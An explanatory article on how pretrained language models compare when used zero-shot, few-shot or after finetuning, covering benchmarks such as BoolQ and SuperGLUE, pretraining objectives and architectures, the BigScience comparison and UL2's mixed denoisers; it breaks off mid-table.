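# Zero-shot, few-shot and finetuned performance of language models: the trade-offs and how they are measured

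## Three ways to use a pretrained language model

A language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually work in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict parts of a large body of text, mostly web pages, from other parts. The text needs no human labels because it already contains the correct answers. In the second, developers apply the model to a task, such as answering questions or summarising news.

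People commonly use a pretrained model (the base model) for a task in three ways. In zero-shot use, they give it only an instruction. In few-shot use, they also put a few solved examples in the prompt, or a single example in one-shot use. In finetuning, they continue training the weights on labelled examples of the task. Researchers score models in each of these regimes, and the rankings often differ. A model that leads when finetuned may do badly when given only an instruction, and vice versa. Researchers disagree about whether developers have to accept that trade-off.

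### One question in three regimes

A single yes/no question is enough to show the difference between the three ways. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset of about 16,000 such questions that people typed into Google, each paired by annotators with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. One of them, printed as a sample in *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), is whether Barq's root beer is a Pepsi product. According to the paragraph, the Barq family owns the brand and the Coca-Cola Company bottles it. The paragraph doesn't mention Pepsi, so answering "no" takes a small inference.

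In the zero-shot setting, the prompt contains the paragraph, the question and a cue such as "answer:", and the model continues the text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used this layout in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* to test GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (weights).

Few-shot prompting puts other BoolQ paragraphs, each with its question and the correct "yes" or "no", before the Barq's prompt. The weights don't change. If the model does better than it did zero-shot, researchers call this in-context learning, though the term implies more than anyone has shown. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, points out that Brown and colleagues did not claim that the model learns a new task this way. The model may only recognise a task from pretraining.

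Finetuning changes the model's weights. The developer runs the model over BoolQ's 9,427 training questions, usually for several passes, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error. Afterwards the input can be just the paragraph and the question, because the training examples have already shaped the weights. Wang and colleagues finetuned BERT, a Google model of roughly 300 million parameters, for at most ten passes, using a separate copy for every task.

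Around 2020, finetuned BERT answered 77.4% of BoolQ's test questions correctly, GPT-3 with examples in the prompt got 76.4%, and the best finetuned system got 91.0%, slightly above the human estimate of 89%. Always answering "yes" gets about 62%, since most of the answers are "yes". GPT-3, which is nearly 600 times the size of BERT, roughly matched it using a few dozen examples instead of thousands. Pretraining contributed to all three models' scores. The best model that Clark and colleagues trained on BoolQ alone, without pretraining, reached only 69.6%.

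The regimes also differ in cost, and in who pays it.

| Regime | Labelled examples | Further training | Text in each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None | None | Paragraph and question, about 120 tokens for BoolQ |
| Few-shot | Usually 10 to 100 in the prompt | None | About 120 tokens more for every example |
| Finetuned | Thousands to hundreds of thousands | One run per task, and a new set of weights to store | Paragraph and question |

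The token counts come from BoolQ's averages of 8.9 tokens per question and 108 per paragraph. Adding ten examples makes every prompt about eleven times as long. GPT-3 could process at most 2,048 tokens at once, which leaves room for roughly fifteen average BoolQ examples. Brown and colleagues report using 32 for this task, so they presumably cut some prompts short.

The reported label count for few-shot prompting is somewhat too low. Brown and colleagues drew a new random set of 32 examples for each BoolQ test question, so the full test used far more than 32 labels. On datasets with a separate development set, they tried several numbers of examples there and kept the best. This still takes much less compute than a training run, but a user with exactly 32 labelled examples may not match the published score.

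Brown and colleagues also give reasons besides cost to prefer one regime over another. Finetuning on a narrow dataset can teach a model the quirks of that dataset, so its score overstates how well it can do the task. An instruction without examples avoids this problem but may be ambiguous. In their example, even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash might wonder which columns to include.

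### From probabilities to a score

A base model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the evaluator has to turn those probabilities into an answer. One way is to compare likelihoods, by appending each permitted answer to the prompt and choosing the one to which the model gives the highest probability. If "no" gets 0.41 and "yes" gets 0.22, the evaluator records "no", even though the remaining 0.37 went to other words.

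Answers of unequal length need a correction, since every extra token multiplies in another number below one. Suppose one option has two tokens with a probability of 0.3 each and another has five tokens with 0.5 each. The products are 0.09 and 0.03, so the short option wins. Per token, the long one does. Brown and colleagues compared per-token likelihoods on most multiple-choice tasks. On three of them they got better results by dividing by how likely the answer is anyway:

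score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | the bare cue "Answer:")

This takes away the advantage of an option that is simply a common phrase.

The other way is free generation, in which the model produces a token, the program adds it to the input, and the process repeats until the answer ends. The evaluator then compares the output with a reference answer, by exact match or by a measure of shared words. Summaries and translations have no list of options to compare, so they require generation.

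The scoring method can change the result. Zero-shot, a model might continue the Barq's prompt with "Coca-Cola bottles it", a sensible reply that gets no credit under exact match. This problem would not show up under likelihood scoring, which compares only the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Examples in the prompt help partly by showing the expected form. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot and 86.4% with examples in a fill-in-the-blank format, likely because the plain passage doesn't indicate that exactly one word should follow.

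A zero-shot score also depends on the wording of the prompt. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) evaluated the same models with two sets of prompts. One set came from the GPT-3 paper and had been tuned by hand for GPT-3. The other came from a community project that aimed for natural and varied phrasing. For every model and task, the tuned prompt scored higher than the average community prompt, and the gap was widest for GPT-like models without further training.

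A finetuned model can work without either scoring method. In the SuperGLUE work, Wang and colleagues fed BERT the question and the paragraph together, then passed the vector from one special position to a small classifier with two outputs, called a classification head. BERT needs a component like this because it makes one prediction per input token and cannot write a reply of arbitrary length. A head is small and fast, and it cannot return an invalid answer. But its weights are useless until they are trained, so a model that depends on a head cannot be used zero-shot.

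The alternative is to finetune the model to write the label as a word. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, did this for every task with T5, a family of models from Google. T5 could then answer a classification question with a word that isn't one of the labels, such as "hamburger". They would have marked this wrong, but they never saw it happen. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *UL2*, advise against models that need task-specific heads, except to predict a number or save some computation.

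### What a model predicts during pretraining

Pretraining objectives differ in which part of the text the model must predict and which part it can see when predicting. Raffel and colleagues illustrate several of them on the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." Three of these objectives matter most for the trade-off between zero-shot, few-shot and finetuned performance.

| Objective | Input | Target |
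|---|---|---|
| Causal language modelling | The words so far | The next word, at every position |
| Prefix language modelling | Thank you for inviting | me to your party last week. |
| Span corruption | Thank you (gap A) me to your party (gap B) week. | (gap A) for inviting (gap B) last (end) |

GPT-3 was trained with causal language modelling, in which the model predicts "you" from "Thank", then "for" from "Thank you", and so on to the full stop. Prefix language modelling splits the text at a random point. Before the split, each word's representation can depend on the words on both sides of it, so "Thank" can depend on "inviting". The model then predicts the rest from left to right. Span corruption, the T5 objective, replaces short stretches anywhere in the text with numbered markers, and the model writes out the missing words after the matching markers. Here it can use the words on both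 sides of each gap to restore "for inviting" and "last".

Tay and colleagues show that the same three parameters can describe all three objectives: the average length of the hidden spans (μ), the share of the text that they hide (r) and their number (n). For a text of length L, causal language modelling is roughly μ = L, r = 1, n = 1, so a single span covers everything. Prefix language modelling with a prefix of P tokens is μ = L − P, r = 1 − P/L, n = 1, and the span must reach the end of the text. The sample sentence has 11 tokens including the full stop, so a prefix of four leaves a span of seven and an r of about 0.64. Standard span corruption has an average span of about 3 tokens and an r of 0.15, with as many spans as that requires. A developer can mix several settings of these parameters in one training run.

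The objectives also differ in how many tokens the model learns to predict from the same text. In the 2022 comparison by Wang and colleagues, the models predicted every token under causal language modelling, half of them on average under prefix language modelling and about 18% under span corruption. They kept the number of tokens processed equal, because that determines the compute needed for training, and accepted the unequal number of predictions as a property of the objectives.

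*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) points out that a T5 model pretrained only on span corruption has never been trained on ordinary text without markers, and that every target in its training began with a marker. It has therefore not been trained to simply continue a prompt, which matters for zero-shot use. The paper addresses this by pretraining T5 further to produce the rest of a natural text from its start.

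### Decoder-only and encoder-decoder models

Nearly all these models are Transformers, networks made of stacked layers that repeatedly mix information between the positions of a text. In the mixing step, which is called self-attention, the new vector at position i is a weighted average of the old ones:

y_i = Σ_j w_ij · x_j

A mask sets some of the weights to zero. With a causal mask, w_ij is zero whenever j comes after i, so no position can use later text.

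A decoder-only model such as GPT-3 is a single stack that processes the prompt and answer as one sequence under a causal mask. An encoder-decoder model such as T5 has two stacks. The encoder processes the input without a mask, and the decoder generates the output from left to right while attending to the encoder's output. When the paragraph comes before the question in the Barq's prompt, a decoder-only model's vectors for the paragraph cannot depend on the question. In an encoder they can, so the word "bottled" may get a different representation when the question is about ownership. Raffel and colleagues describe the decoder-only restriction as a known drawback for tasks with a clear input. A prefix language model, also called a non-causal decoder, is a compromise that has one stack but lifts the mask over the input.

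A model's architecture and its pretraining objective are separate choices, but their effects are easy to confuse because developers usually pair causal language modelling with decoder-only models and span corruption with encoder-decoders.

Encoder-decoder and decoder-only models are hard to compare fairly because researchers can't match both parameters and computation. An encoder-decoder with L layers in each stack has about as many parameters as a decoder-only model with 2L layers. But each token passes through only one of its stacks, so it needs about as much computation as a decoder-only model with L layers. Most studies in this debate match computation, which gives the encoder-decoder about twice the parameters. In the 2022 comparison by Wang and colleagues, the encoder-decoder had 11 billion parameters and the decoder-only model had 4.8 billion. The extra parameters are an unfair advantage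 if memory is the main constraint, but not if processor time is.

### SuperGLUE

For the finetuned regime, and often for the others, researchers have relied on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight English language-understanding tasks that includes BoolQ.

| Task | What the model must do | Training examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a paragraph | 9,427 | Accuracy |
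| CB | Judge whether a writer is committed to the truth of a clause | 250 | Accuracy, F1 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect of an event from two options | 400 | Accuracy |
| MultiRC | Mark each proposed answer about a paragraph true or false | 5,100 | F1, exact match |
| ReCoRD | Fill a blank with a name from a news article | 101,000 | F1, exact match |
| RTE | Decide whether one text implies another | 2,500 | Accuracy |
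| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two contexts | 6,000 | Accuracy |
| WSC | Decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 554 | Accuracy |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of the model's picks that are correct) and recall (the fraction of correct answers that the model picks). Exact match on MultiRC is strict because a question counts only if the model correctly judges every answer proposed for it.

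The overall score is the average across tasks, weighted equally, and where a task has two metrics, those are averaged first. Finetuned BERT scored 69.0 overall: 77.4 on BoolQ, 79.7 on CB (the mean of 83.6 and 75.7), 70.6 on COPA, 47.0 on MultiRC, 71.7 on ReCoRD, 71.6 on RTE, 69.5 on WiC and 64.3 on WSC. Always guessing the most frequent answer scores 47.1, so results should be compared with that rather than with zero. For the human baseline, Wang and colleagues used published estimates for four tasks and had crowdworkers label samples of the other four after a short training phase. Humans scored 89.8 overall, with task scores ranging from 66.9 on MultiRC to 100 on COPA and WSC.

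SuperGLUE's equally weighted average can conceal large differences on individual tasks. With 32 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 averaged 71.8, a little above BERT, but it scored 92.0 on COPA against BERT's 70.6, and 49.4 on WiC, no better than chance, against BERT's 69.5. Small differences in the average can also be noise. Raffel and colleagues trained the same T5 baseline ten times from scratch and found a standard deviation of about 0.4 points on the SuperGLUE average, and of more than 3 points on the F1 score for CB, which has only 56 validation examples. Pretraining had a much larger effect, raising that model's average from 53.0 to 71.4. The suite is now used as a general marker of progress in the field, as *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) observes, though eight tasks are a narrow basis for that.

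### GEM and ROUGE-L

SuperGLUE has no tasks in which the model writes its own text, because its designers wanted automatic metrics that agree with human judgement and thought that those for generated text often fell short. *The GEM Benchmark* (Gehrmann, Adewumi and colleagues, 2021) tests text generation with eleven datasets in 18 languages, covering summarisation, simplification, dialogue and turning structured data into sentences. It deliberately scores each system on many metrics instead of giving a single leaderboard number.

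Three of the datasets come up often in the debate over regimes, largely because Tay and colleagues chose them to test UL2, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

- XSum pairs a news article with a very short summary, which is really the article's own introductory sentence. Such sentences often contain facts that the rest of the article lacks. Gehrmann and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on 500 hand-checked pairs and kept only those it confidently rated as faithful.
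- ToTTo gives the model a table with some cells highlighted, and the model must write one sentence that describes them.
- Schema-Guided Dialog gives the model a customer's last message and a formal description of what a virtual assistant should reply, and the model must put that reply into words.

Tay and colleagues score all three with ROUGE-L, one of a family of metrics that count shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in the output and the reference, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the output, and recall is the length of the sequence divided by the length of the reference. The usual score is the F1 of precision and recall, which equals twice the length of the shared sequence divided by the combined length of the output and reference.

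Suppose the reference is "The council approved the new bridge", which has six words. One system writes "The council rejected the new bridge", also six words. The shared sequence is "the council the new bridge", which has five words, so the score is 10/12, or 0.83. Another system writes "Councillors gave the bridge the green light", which has seven words and a shared sequence of only two, so it scores 4/13, or 0.31. The wrong summary scores much higher than the correct one. Gehrmann and colleagues warn of this weakness and add that ROUGE tends to favour longer summaries. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey of such metrics, treats summarisation as a task that needs several metrics at once, including checks of factual correctness.

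Scores are not comparable across the datasets either. Gehrmann and colleagues published finetuned baselines with ROUGE-L scores (out of 100) of 38.1 on XSum, 52.6 on Schema-Guided Dialog and 60.1 on ToTTo. The XSum score is lowest at least in part because an article can be summarised in many reasonable ways, and ROUGE-L measures overlap with only one of them.

### Pareto dominance

When models are compared across several regimes and suites, "the better model" often has no clear meaning. Averaging the scores into one number requires weights, and any choice of weights is open to objection. Pareto dominance is a weaker comparison that needs no weights. Let models A and B have scores a₁, …, a_k and b₁, …, b_k on k measures, with higher scores better. A dominates B if a_i ≥ b_i for every i and a_j > b_j for at least one j. A model is Pareto-efficient within a set if no other model in the set dominates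 it, and the Pareto frontier consists of all the Pareto-efficient models.

Take three invented models and two measures.

| Model | Zero-shot accuracy | Finetuned accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 70 | 80 |
| Birch | 60 | 90 |
| Cedar | 58 | 85 |

Birch dominates Cedar because it is ahead on both measures. Ash and Birch each lead on one measure, so neither dominates the other, and the two form the frontier. Ash leads Cedar by 12 points zero-shot but trails it by 5 after finetuning, so it does not dominate Cedar. Cedar is therefore the better choice for someone who needs a finetuned model and cannot get Birch.

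Being on the frontier is much weaker than dominating the rivals, and it depends on which models and measures are in the table. Without Birch in the table, Cedar becomes Pareto-efficient without having improved. If the table gains a few-shot column in which Cedar scores 75 and Birch 72, Cedar is on the frontier even with Birch present. As measures are added, it gets harder for any model to dominate another, so being efficient means less. Tay and colleagues describe UL2 as Pareto-efficient with respect to zero-shot use and finetuning, and how much that means depends on which models and measures they compared.

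## The view that the training recipe decides where a model is strong

One view is that developers largely decide where a model will be strong when they choose its training recipe. On this view, a causal decoder like GPT-3 will do better when it gets only a prompt, while an encoder-decoder trained on span corruption, like T5, will do better after finetuning. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained families of models that differ in little besides architecture and objective. Comparing GPT-3 with T5 can't establish the view, since they also differ in size, data and length of training.

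### The T5 experiments on finetuning

The finetuning half of the claim goes back to Raffel and colleagues. Before building the large T5 models, they pretrained small ones on about 34 billion tokens each and finetuned them all on the same tasks. They combined each architecture with two objectives. One was language modelling. The other was denoising, an early version of span corruption that picks the hidden 15% of tokens one by one. The SuperGLUE averages after finetuning were:

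| Architecture | Relative number of parameters | Denoising | Language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 2 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| Encoder-decoder, same weights in both stacks | 1 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Non-causal decoder | 1 | 68.1 | 64.9 |
| Causal decoder | 1 | 55.0 | 56.5 |

The encoder-decoder's extra parameters explain little of its lead, because a version that shares one set of weights between the encoder and decoder has no more parameters than the decoder-only models and scored only 0.6 points lower. Masking spans of three tokens on average, instead of scattered single tokens, then raised the encoder-decoder's score to 72.5, and this masking method became the standard T5 objective.

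Raffel and colleagues concluded that denoising always beats language modelling as preparation for finetuning, which is slightly too strong. The causal decoder scored 1.5 points higher on SuperGLUE with language modelling, although it did better with denoising on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test (61.1 against 53.8). Researchers still use the overall result as a reference point. For example, *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026) takes it as given and looks for an objective that works as well without span corruption's inefficiencies.

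These experiments covered only half of the question, because the models were small and Raffel and colleagues scored them only after finetuning.

### The BigScience comparison

BigScience, a year-long research workshop, needed to choose a training recipe for the 176-billion-parameter multilingual model it planned to train. Its architecture group ran the 2022 comparison by Wang and colleagues, whose findings on prompt wording came up earlier. At the time, nobody had systematically compared recipes on zero-shot performance.

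The group trained six models, one for each workable pair of architecture and objective. It trained the causal decoder with causal language modelling or span corruption, and the non-causal decoder and the encoder-decoder with prefix language modelling or span corruption. Each model processed 168 billion tokens of C4, the web-text collection that Raffel and colleagues built for T5. To keep computation about equal, the decoder-only models had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders 11 billion.

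Wang and colleagues then scored the models zero-shot twice, first immediately after pretraining and again after multitask finetuning on 13 billion tokens of prompts and answers from the training set of T0, an earlier instruction-tuned version of T5. The second score still counts as zero-shot because nearly all the test tasks were absent from the finetuning data. The study therefore measures how well each recipe responds to instruction tuning. It doesn't directly measure performance after single-task finetuning, but Wang and colleagues observed that broadly the same recipes do well in both cases.

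They used two suites. EAI-Eval has about 30 tasks with one prompt each, mostly modelled on the GPT-3 paper. T0-Eval has 11 datasets with several prompts each, and a dataset's score is the median over its prompts. Ten of these datasets are also in EAI-Eval, with differently worded prompts. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Architecture and objective | EAI-Eval, before finetuning | T0-Eval, before | EAI-Eval, after | T0-Eval, after |
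|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder, causal language modelling | 44.2 | 42.4 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Causal decoder, span corruption | – | – | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| Non-causal decoder, prefix language modelling | 43.5 | 41.8 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Non-causal decoder, span corruption | – | – | 51.0 | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder, prefix language modelling | 39.9 | 41.7 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Encoder-decoder, span corruption | – | – | 51.3 | 60.6 |
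| Chance | 32.9 | 41.7 | 32.9 | 41.7 |

Before finetuning, the causal decoder leads. Wang and colleagues left the span-corruption models out of this comparison because, halfway through pretraining, those models scored 34.6 to 37.8 on EAI-Eval, not far above chance. The models trained with language modelling scored 39.6 to 42.4 at the same point.

After multitask finetuning the order changes, and the encoder-decoder pretrained with span corruption comes first on both suites. With 84 billion tokens of pretraining, it scored 56.5 on T0-Eval after finetuning, more than any other pair of architecture and pretraining objective scored with the full 168 billion.

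Two outside models that the group scored for comparison make the recipe look even more important. The first, the 11-billion-parameter T5, was pretrained with span corruption on 1.28 trillion tokens, then with prefix language modelling on another 131 billion to make it easier to prompt. Without multitask finetuning, it scored 39.0 on EAI-Eval, while the causal decoder scored 44.2 with less than half the parameters and about an eighth of the training tokens. The second, T0, starts from the same T5. It scored 52.2 and 62.5, only 0.9 and 1.9 points above the encoder-decoder that the group had pretrained on 168 billion tokens.

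### How firm the reversal is

The evidence that the causal decoder leads before finetuning comes only from EAI-Eval. On T0-Eval, all three language-modelling models scored within a point of chance, so those scores cannot be used to rank them. EAI-Eval uses the prompts tuned for GPT-3, which is also a causal decoder. These prompts tend to present a task as text to continue, without explaining it, which suits causal decoders.

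The choice of tasks matters too. Much of the causal decoder's advantage on the tasks outside T0-Eval comes from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply a passage's last word. Causal language modelling trains a model to do almost exactly that. LAMBADA can't account for the causal decoder's whole 4.3-point lead over the encoder-decoder, because one task can shift an average over 30 tasks by at most 3.3 points. But the lead over the non-causal decoder was only 0.7 points, which a 21-point difference on LAMBADA alone would produce. So the first half of the reversal is reasonably good evidence against the encoder-decoder as a base model for prompting, but weak evidence for one kind of decoder over the other.

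After multitask finetuning, the span-corruption encoder-decoder beat the causal decoder by 9.2 points on T0-Eval but by only 0.9 on EAI-Eval. Wang and colleagues traced the difference to the tasks. When they used EAI-Eval prompts throughout, encoder-decoders did better on the datasets from T0-Eval, and the causal decoder did better on the remaining tasks. Three of those remaining tasks were also in the finetuning data, so they don't test generalisation. The group pretrained only one model for each pair of architecture and objective, which makes a gap of 0.9 points hard to interpret.

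A reader whose hardware has limited memory might also object that the winning model has more than twice the parameters of the causal decoder. At equal size, the reversal still holds but is much smaller. A non-causal decoder trained with span corruption, with the same 4.8 billion parameters as the causal decoder, scored 0.6 points higher on EAI-Eval and 3.8 points higher on T0-Eval.

Artetxe, Du and colleagues at Meta independently found support for this view in the same year. In *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training* (2022), they trained 24 models of up to 6.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with six variants of mask and objective. Letting tokens attend in both directions improved gap-filling and performance after finetuning, but worsened next-word prediction and zero-shot performance. The pattern was the same across the sizes they tried. For example,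 a model trained on a mixture of masking and language modelling had about 5% higher perplexity in next-word prediction than a pure causal model at both 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters.

### Why the recipe would have this effect

One proposed mechanism is the ability to read the input in both directions. The T5 experiments come close to isolating it, because the causal and non-causal decoders had the same number of parameters and required the same amount of computation. When both were trained with a language modelling objective, removing the mask over the input raised the finetuned SuperGLUE score from 56.5 to 64.9 and the SQuAD score from 53.8 to 76.9. This explains why a model with an unmasked input would do better after finetuning, but not why it would do worse from a prompt.

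Researchers point to the share of tokens that carry a loss, meaning those whose prediction is scored and used to adjust the weights. In BigScience runs of 168 billion tokens, the causal decoder was scored on every token, a prefix model on about 84 billion (half) and a span-corruption model on about 30 billion (18%), for roughly the same compute. Yi Tay, who led the work on UL2, calls this low "loss exposure" in the blog post *What happened to BERT & T5?* and regards it as a big drawback of denoising methods, such as span corruption, when they are the only objective. Tay thinks denoising is best used to supplement ordinary language modelling.

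A result from Artetxe and colleagues fits this explanation. They asked models to predict the last 20% of a document from the first 80%, which is close to what prefix language modelling trains for. The prefix model should have had an advantage because it could read the first part in both directions. But at 355 million parameters, its perplexity was 15.88, slightly worse than the causal model's 15.67. They attribute this to the prefix model having fewer scored tokens in training. Every model processed the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment doesn't separate that cause from others. Training a prefix model for twice as long would have been a more direct test.

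The number of scored tokens can't be the whole explanation either. In the BigScience study, the non-causal decoder and the encoder-decoder both trained on prefix language modelling with the same share of scored tokens, yet the encoder-decoder trailed by 3.6 points on EAI-Eval before finetuning. The objective with the fewest scored tokens produced the best model after finetuning. The number of scored tokens seems to matter most for a model's ability to continue text. Span corruption's artificial format probably contributes to the differences as well.

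### Converting a model from one recipe to another

If the best recipe depends on the use, a developer who wants both uses needs two pretraining runs. Wang and colleagues tested whether the second run could be shorter if it started from the first model's weights. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* had already described a similar step for T5, an extra stage of language modelling. Converting between the two kinds of decoder is simple. The developer switches the attention mask, keeps every weight and continues pretraining with the other objective.

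The BigScience group counted the extra training tokens the converted model needed to match the loss of a model trained from scratch on 168 billion tokens.

- From a non-causal decoder with span corruption to a causal decoder with causal language modelling, it took 105 billion tokens, or 63%. Both models together cost about 1.6 times as much as one.
- In the opposite direction it took about 51 billion, or 30%, so both models cost about 1.3 times as much as one.

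Wang and colleagues recommend the direction that takes less compute, which starts with causal language modelling. They also checked whether a lower loss meant better answers by training the causal decoder on 51 billion more tokens and then applying multitask finetuning. The final model scored 52.3 on EAI-Eval and 54.9 on T0-Eval when the extra training used span corruption with no causal mask on the input, compared with 51.3 and 52.1 when it used more causal language modelling.

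The paper describes the converted model as the best by a significant margin, but this holds only on T0-Eval. On EAI-Eval, a second control, which also got more causal language modelling but was multitask finetuned with the input unmasked, matched the converted model's score of 52.3. Even on T0-Eval, the converted model scored well below the 60.6 of the encoder-decoder trained on span corruption from the start, despite having trained on 51 billion more tokens.

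Converting an encoder-decoder didn't work. The group fed the encoder an empty input and trained the decoder on causal language modelling, but it learned more slowly than a new model would have, and they stopped the run. This conversion discards the encoder's trained weights, while changing the attention mask keeps all of the model's weights.

More recent work has studied conversion in smaller models, mostly encoder-only ones like BERT, which learn by restoring hidden tokens in place (masked language modelling). Two groups reached opposite conclusions in 2025. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters and finetuned them on classification, question answering and search. Masked language modelling generally gave better results than causal language modelling, but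 using causal modelling for the first quarter of training and masked modelling for the rest reliably beat masked modelling alone. Converting a finished causal model also worked better than giving a finished masked model the same extra training.

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, trained pairs of encoders and decoders of up to 1 billion parameters on about 2 trillion tokens, with identical data and settings apart from the mask and objective. Their results strongly support the recipe view. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.2 after finetuning and a 400-million-parameter decoder scored 88.2. The decoders did better on generative tasks. Converting models with the opposite objective didn't close either gap. A converted decoder was no better on MNLI than before, and in search the converted 400-million-parameter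 decoder scored slightly below the encoder (41.4 against 42.2).

Weller and colleagues suspect that the other group's result reflects its short pretraining of 100 billion tokens, a stage at which causal models still benefit from having a loss on every token. The length of the conversion relative to pretraining may also matter. Both groups converted for roughly 50 billion tokens, which was about half the length of the other group's pretraining but about 2.5% of Weller's. The successful BigScience conversion was 30% as long as pretraining. If this proportion determines the result, the two findings are compatible, and models pretrained for longer need more compute to convert. Neither group tested this directly.

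A temporary change of training objective can have a lasting effect. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) adapted existing encoders to biomedical text by training them with a causal mask, then returning to masked language modelling for a tenth as many tokens. On eight French tasks, the smaller model averaged 61.6 after finetuning, against 58.9 for one trained with masked language modelling throughout on equal data and compute. The gain disappeared when they froze the lowest eight of its 22 layers during the causal phase, but remained when they froze the middle layers instead. They link the effect to causal training's loss on every token, which changes the lower layers much more than masked training does. In English the gains were under one point, possibly because the starting model had already been trained on biomedical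 text.

### Choosing a recipe by intended use

As of 2022, the practical advice is to choose the recipe according to how people will use the model. For a model that will work from prompts without further training, the BigScience results favour a causal decoder with causal language modelling. For a model that will undergo multitask finetuning, they favour an encoder-decoder with span corruption. A developer who needs both can pretrain the causal decoder and convert a copy for multitask finetuning, which produces two specialised models for 1.3 times the compute of one.

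BigScience followed this advice when it designed its 176-billion-parameter model. *BLOOM* (2022), the report on that model, explains that finetuning a model of more than 100 billion parameters is unwieldy, so the team compared designs only on zero-shot performance and chose a causal decoder. The team noted that every leading language model above 100 billion parameters at the time was also a causal decoder, despite the T5 results on finetuning. The choice required a large extrapolation because BLOOM has about 37 times as many parameters as the decoders in the comparison.

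BLOOM also shows why the advice can be hard to follow. The team later applied multitask finetuning to it and released the result as BLOOMZ, although their own experiments had favoured a different recipe for that use. Developers have to choose a recipe before pretraining, when they may not know everything people will want from the model. Tay and colleagues tried to avoid the choice by training a single model on a mixture of objectives.

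## The view that one mixed recipe can lead in every regime

UL2, or Unified Language Learner, is the best-known attempt at a mixed recipe. Tay and colleagues note that the answer to which pretrained model to use is often "it depends", and they argue that it shouldn't have to be. If one model worked well in every regime, developers could concentrate their effort on it, and a device with room for only one model could use it for every task. They conjecture that a model will lack abilities that its pretraining never exercises, such as writing long coherent text, so they train UL2 on several kinds of prediction problem at once.

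### One function for every objective

The recipe relies on a single function, SpanCorrupt, which applies span corruption with any chosen mean span length μ, hidden share r and number of spans n. To hide a share r of a text of L tokens in spans of about μ tokens, it needs roughly

n = rL / μ

spans. For a text of 512 tokens, T5's settings (μ = 3, r = 0.15) give about 26 short gaps, while μ = 64 and r = 0.5 give four long ones.

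Causal and prefix language modelling are the settings where a marker replaces a single long span of text. The match with causal language modelling is only approximate, because the marker is still in the model's input.

### The R, S and X denoisers

Tay and colleagues call each setting a denoiser, because the model restores a damaged text. UL2's mixture has seven of them, in three groups.

| Denoiser | Settings | Resembles |
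|---|---|---|
| R (regular) | μ = 3 or 8, with r = 0.15 | T5's span corruption |
| S (sequential) | μ = L/4, r = 0.25, one span at the end | Prefix language modelling |
| X (extreme) | μ = 3, 8 or 64, with r = 0.5; also μ = 64 with r = 0.15 | Something between the other two |

The seven denoisers get about equal shares of the training, so roughly 29% of it is R, 14% is S and 57% is X. On average, UL2 hides about 31% of the text, twice as much as T5 does. The model therefore learns to predict more tokens from the same text, which partly answers the complaint about span corruption's low loss exposure. Tay and colleagues left plain causal language modelling out of the mixture because it is a special case of prefix language modelling.

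This 20-word passage shows the difference, if each word counts as one token: "The ferry left the island at noon but a storm broke an hour later so the captain turned back early."

| Denoiser | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| R (μ = 3, r = 0.15) | The ferry left (gap A) noon but a storm broke an hour later so the captain turned back early | (gap A) the island at |
| S (r = 0.25) | The ferry left the island at noon but a storm broke an hour later so | the captain turned back early |
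| X, short spans (μ = 3, r = 0.5) | The (gap A) island at noon (gap B) an hour later (gap C) turned back early | (gap A) ferry left the (gap B) but a storm broke (gap C) so the captain |
| X, long span (r = 0.5) | The ferry left the island (gap A) the captain turned back early | (gap A) at noon but a storm broke an hour later so |

The passage is too short for a 64-token span, so the last row uses ten words instead. Under R, the neighbouring words greatly narrow the answer, and Tay and colleagues think such short gaps help the model pick up knowledge more than fluency. Under S, the model has to write the ending from only the text before it. Under X, the model has to fill a long gap with ten connected words that lead up to the captain turning back.

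During pretraining, each input starts with a mode token that marks its denoiser as R, S or X. People who later finetune or prompt the model put one of these tokens before their own input, and the model should handle the task the way it handled that denoiser's inputs. Tay and colleagues call this mode switching.

### The results behind the headline figures

Tay and colleagues compared the mixture with five other objectives: causal language modelling, prefix language modelling, span corruption and two other mixtures, one of them an equal mix of causal language modelling and span corruption. The decoder-only models had 167 million parameters and the encoder-decoders 335 million, which makes them roughly compute-matched. Each model trained on about 32 billion tokens of C4. The team scored the models on SuperGLUE and the three GEM datasets, each after finetuning and again with one example in the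 prompt, and on predicting ordinary C4 text, for nine measures in all.

| Measure | GPT-like (causal decoder) | T5-like (span-corruption encoder-decoder) | Equal mix, encoder-decoder | UL2 decoder | UL2 encoder-decoder |
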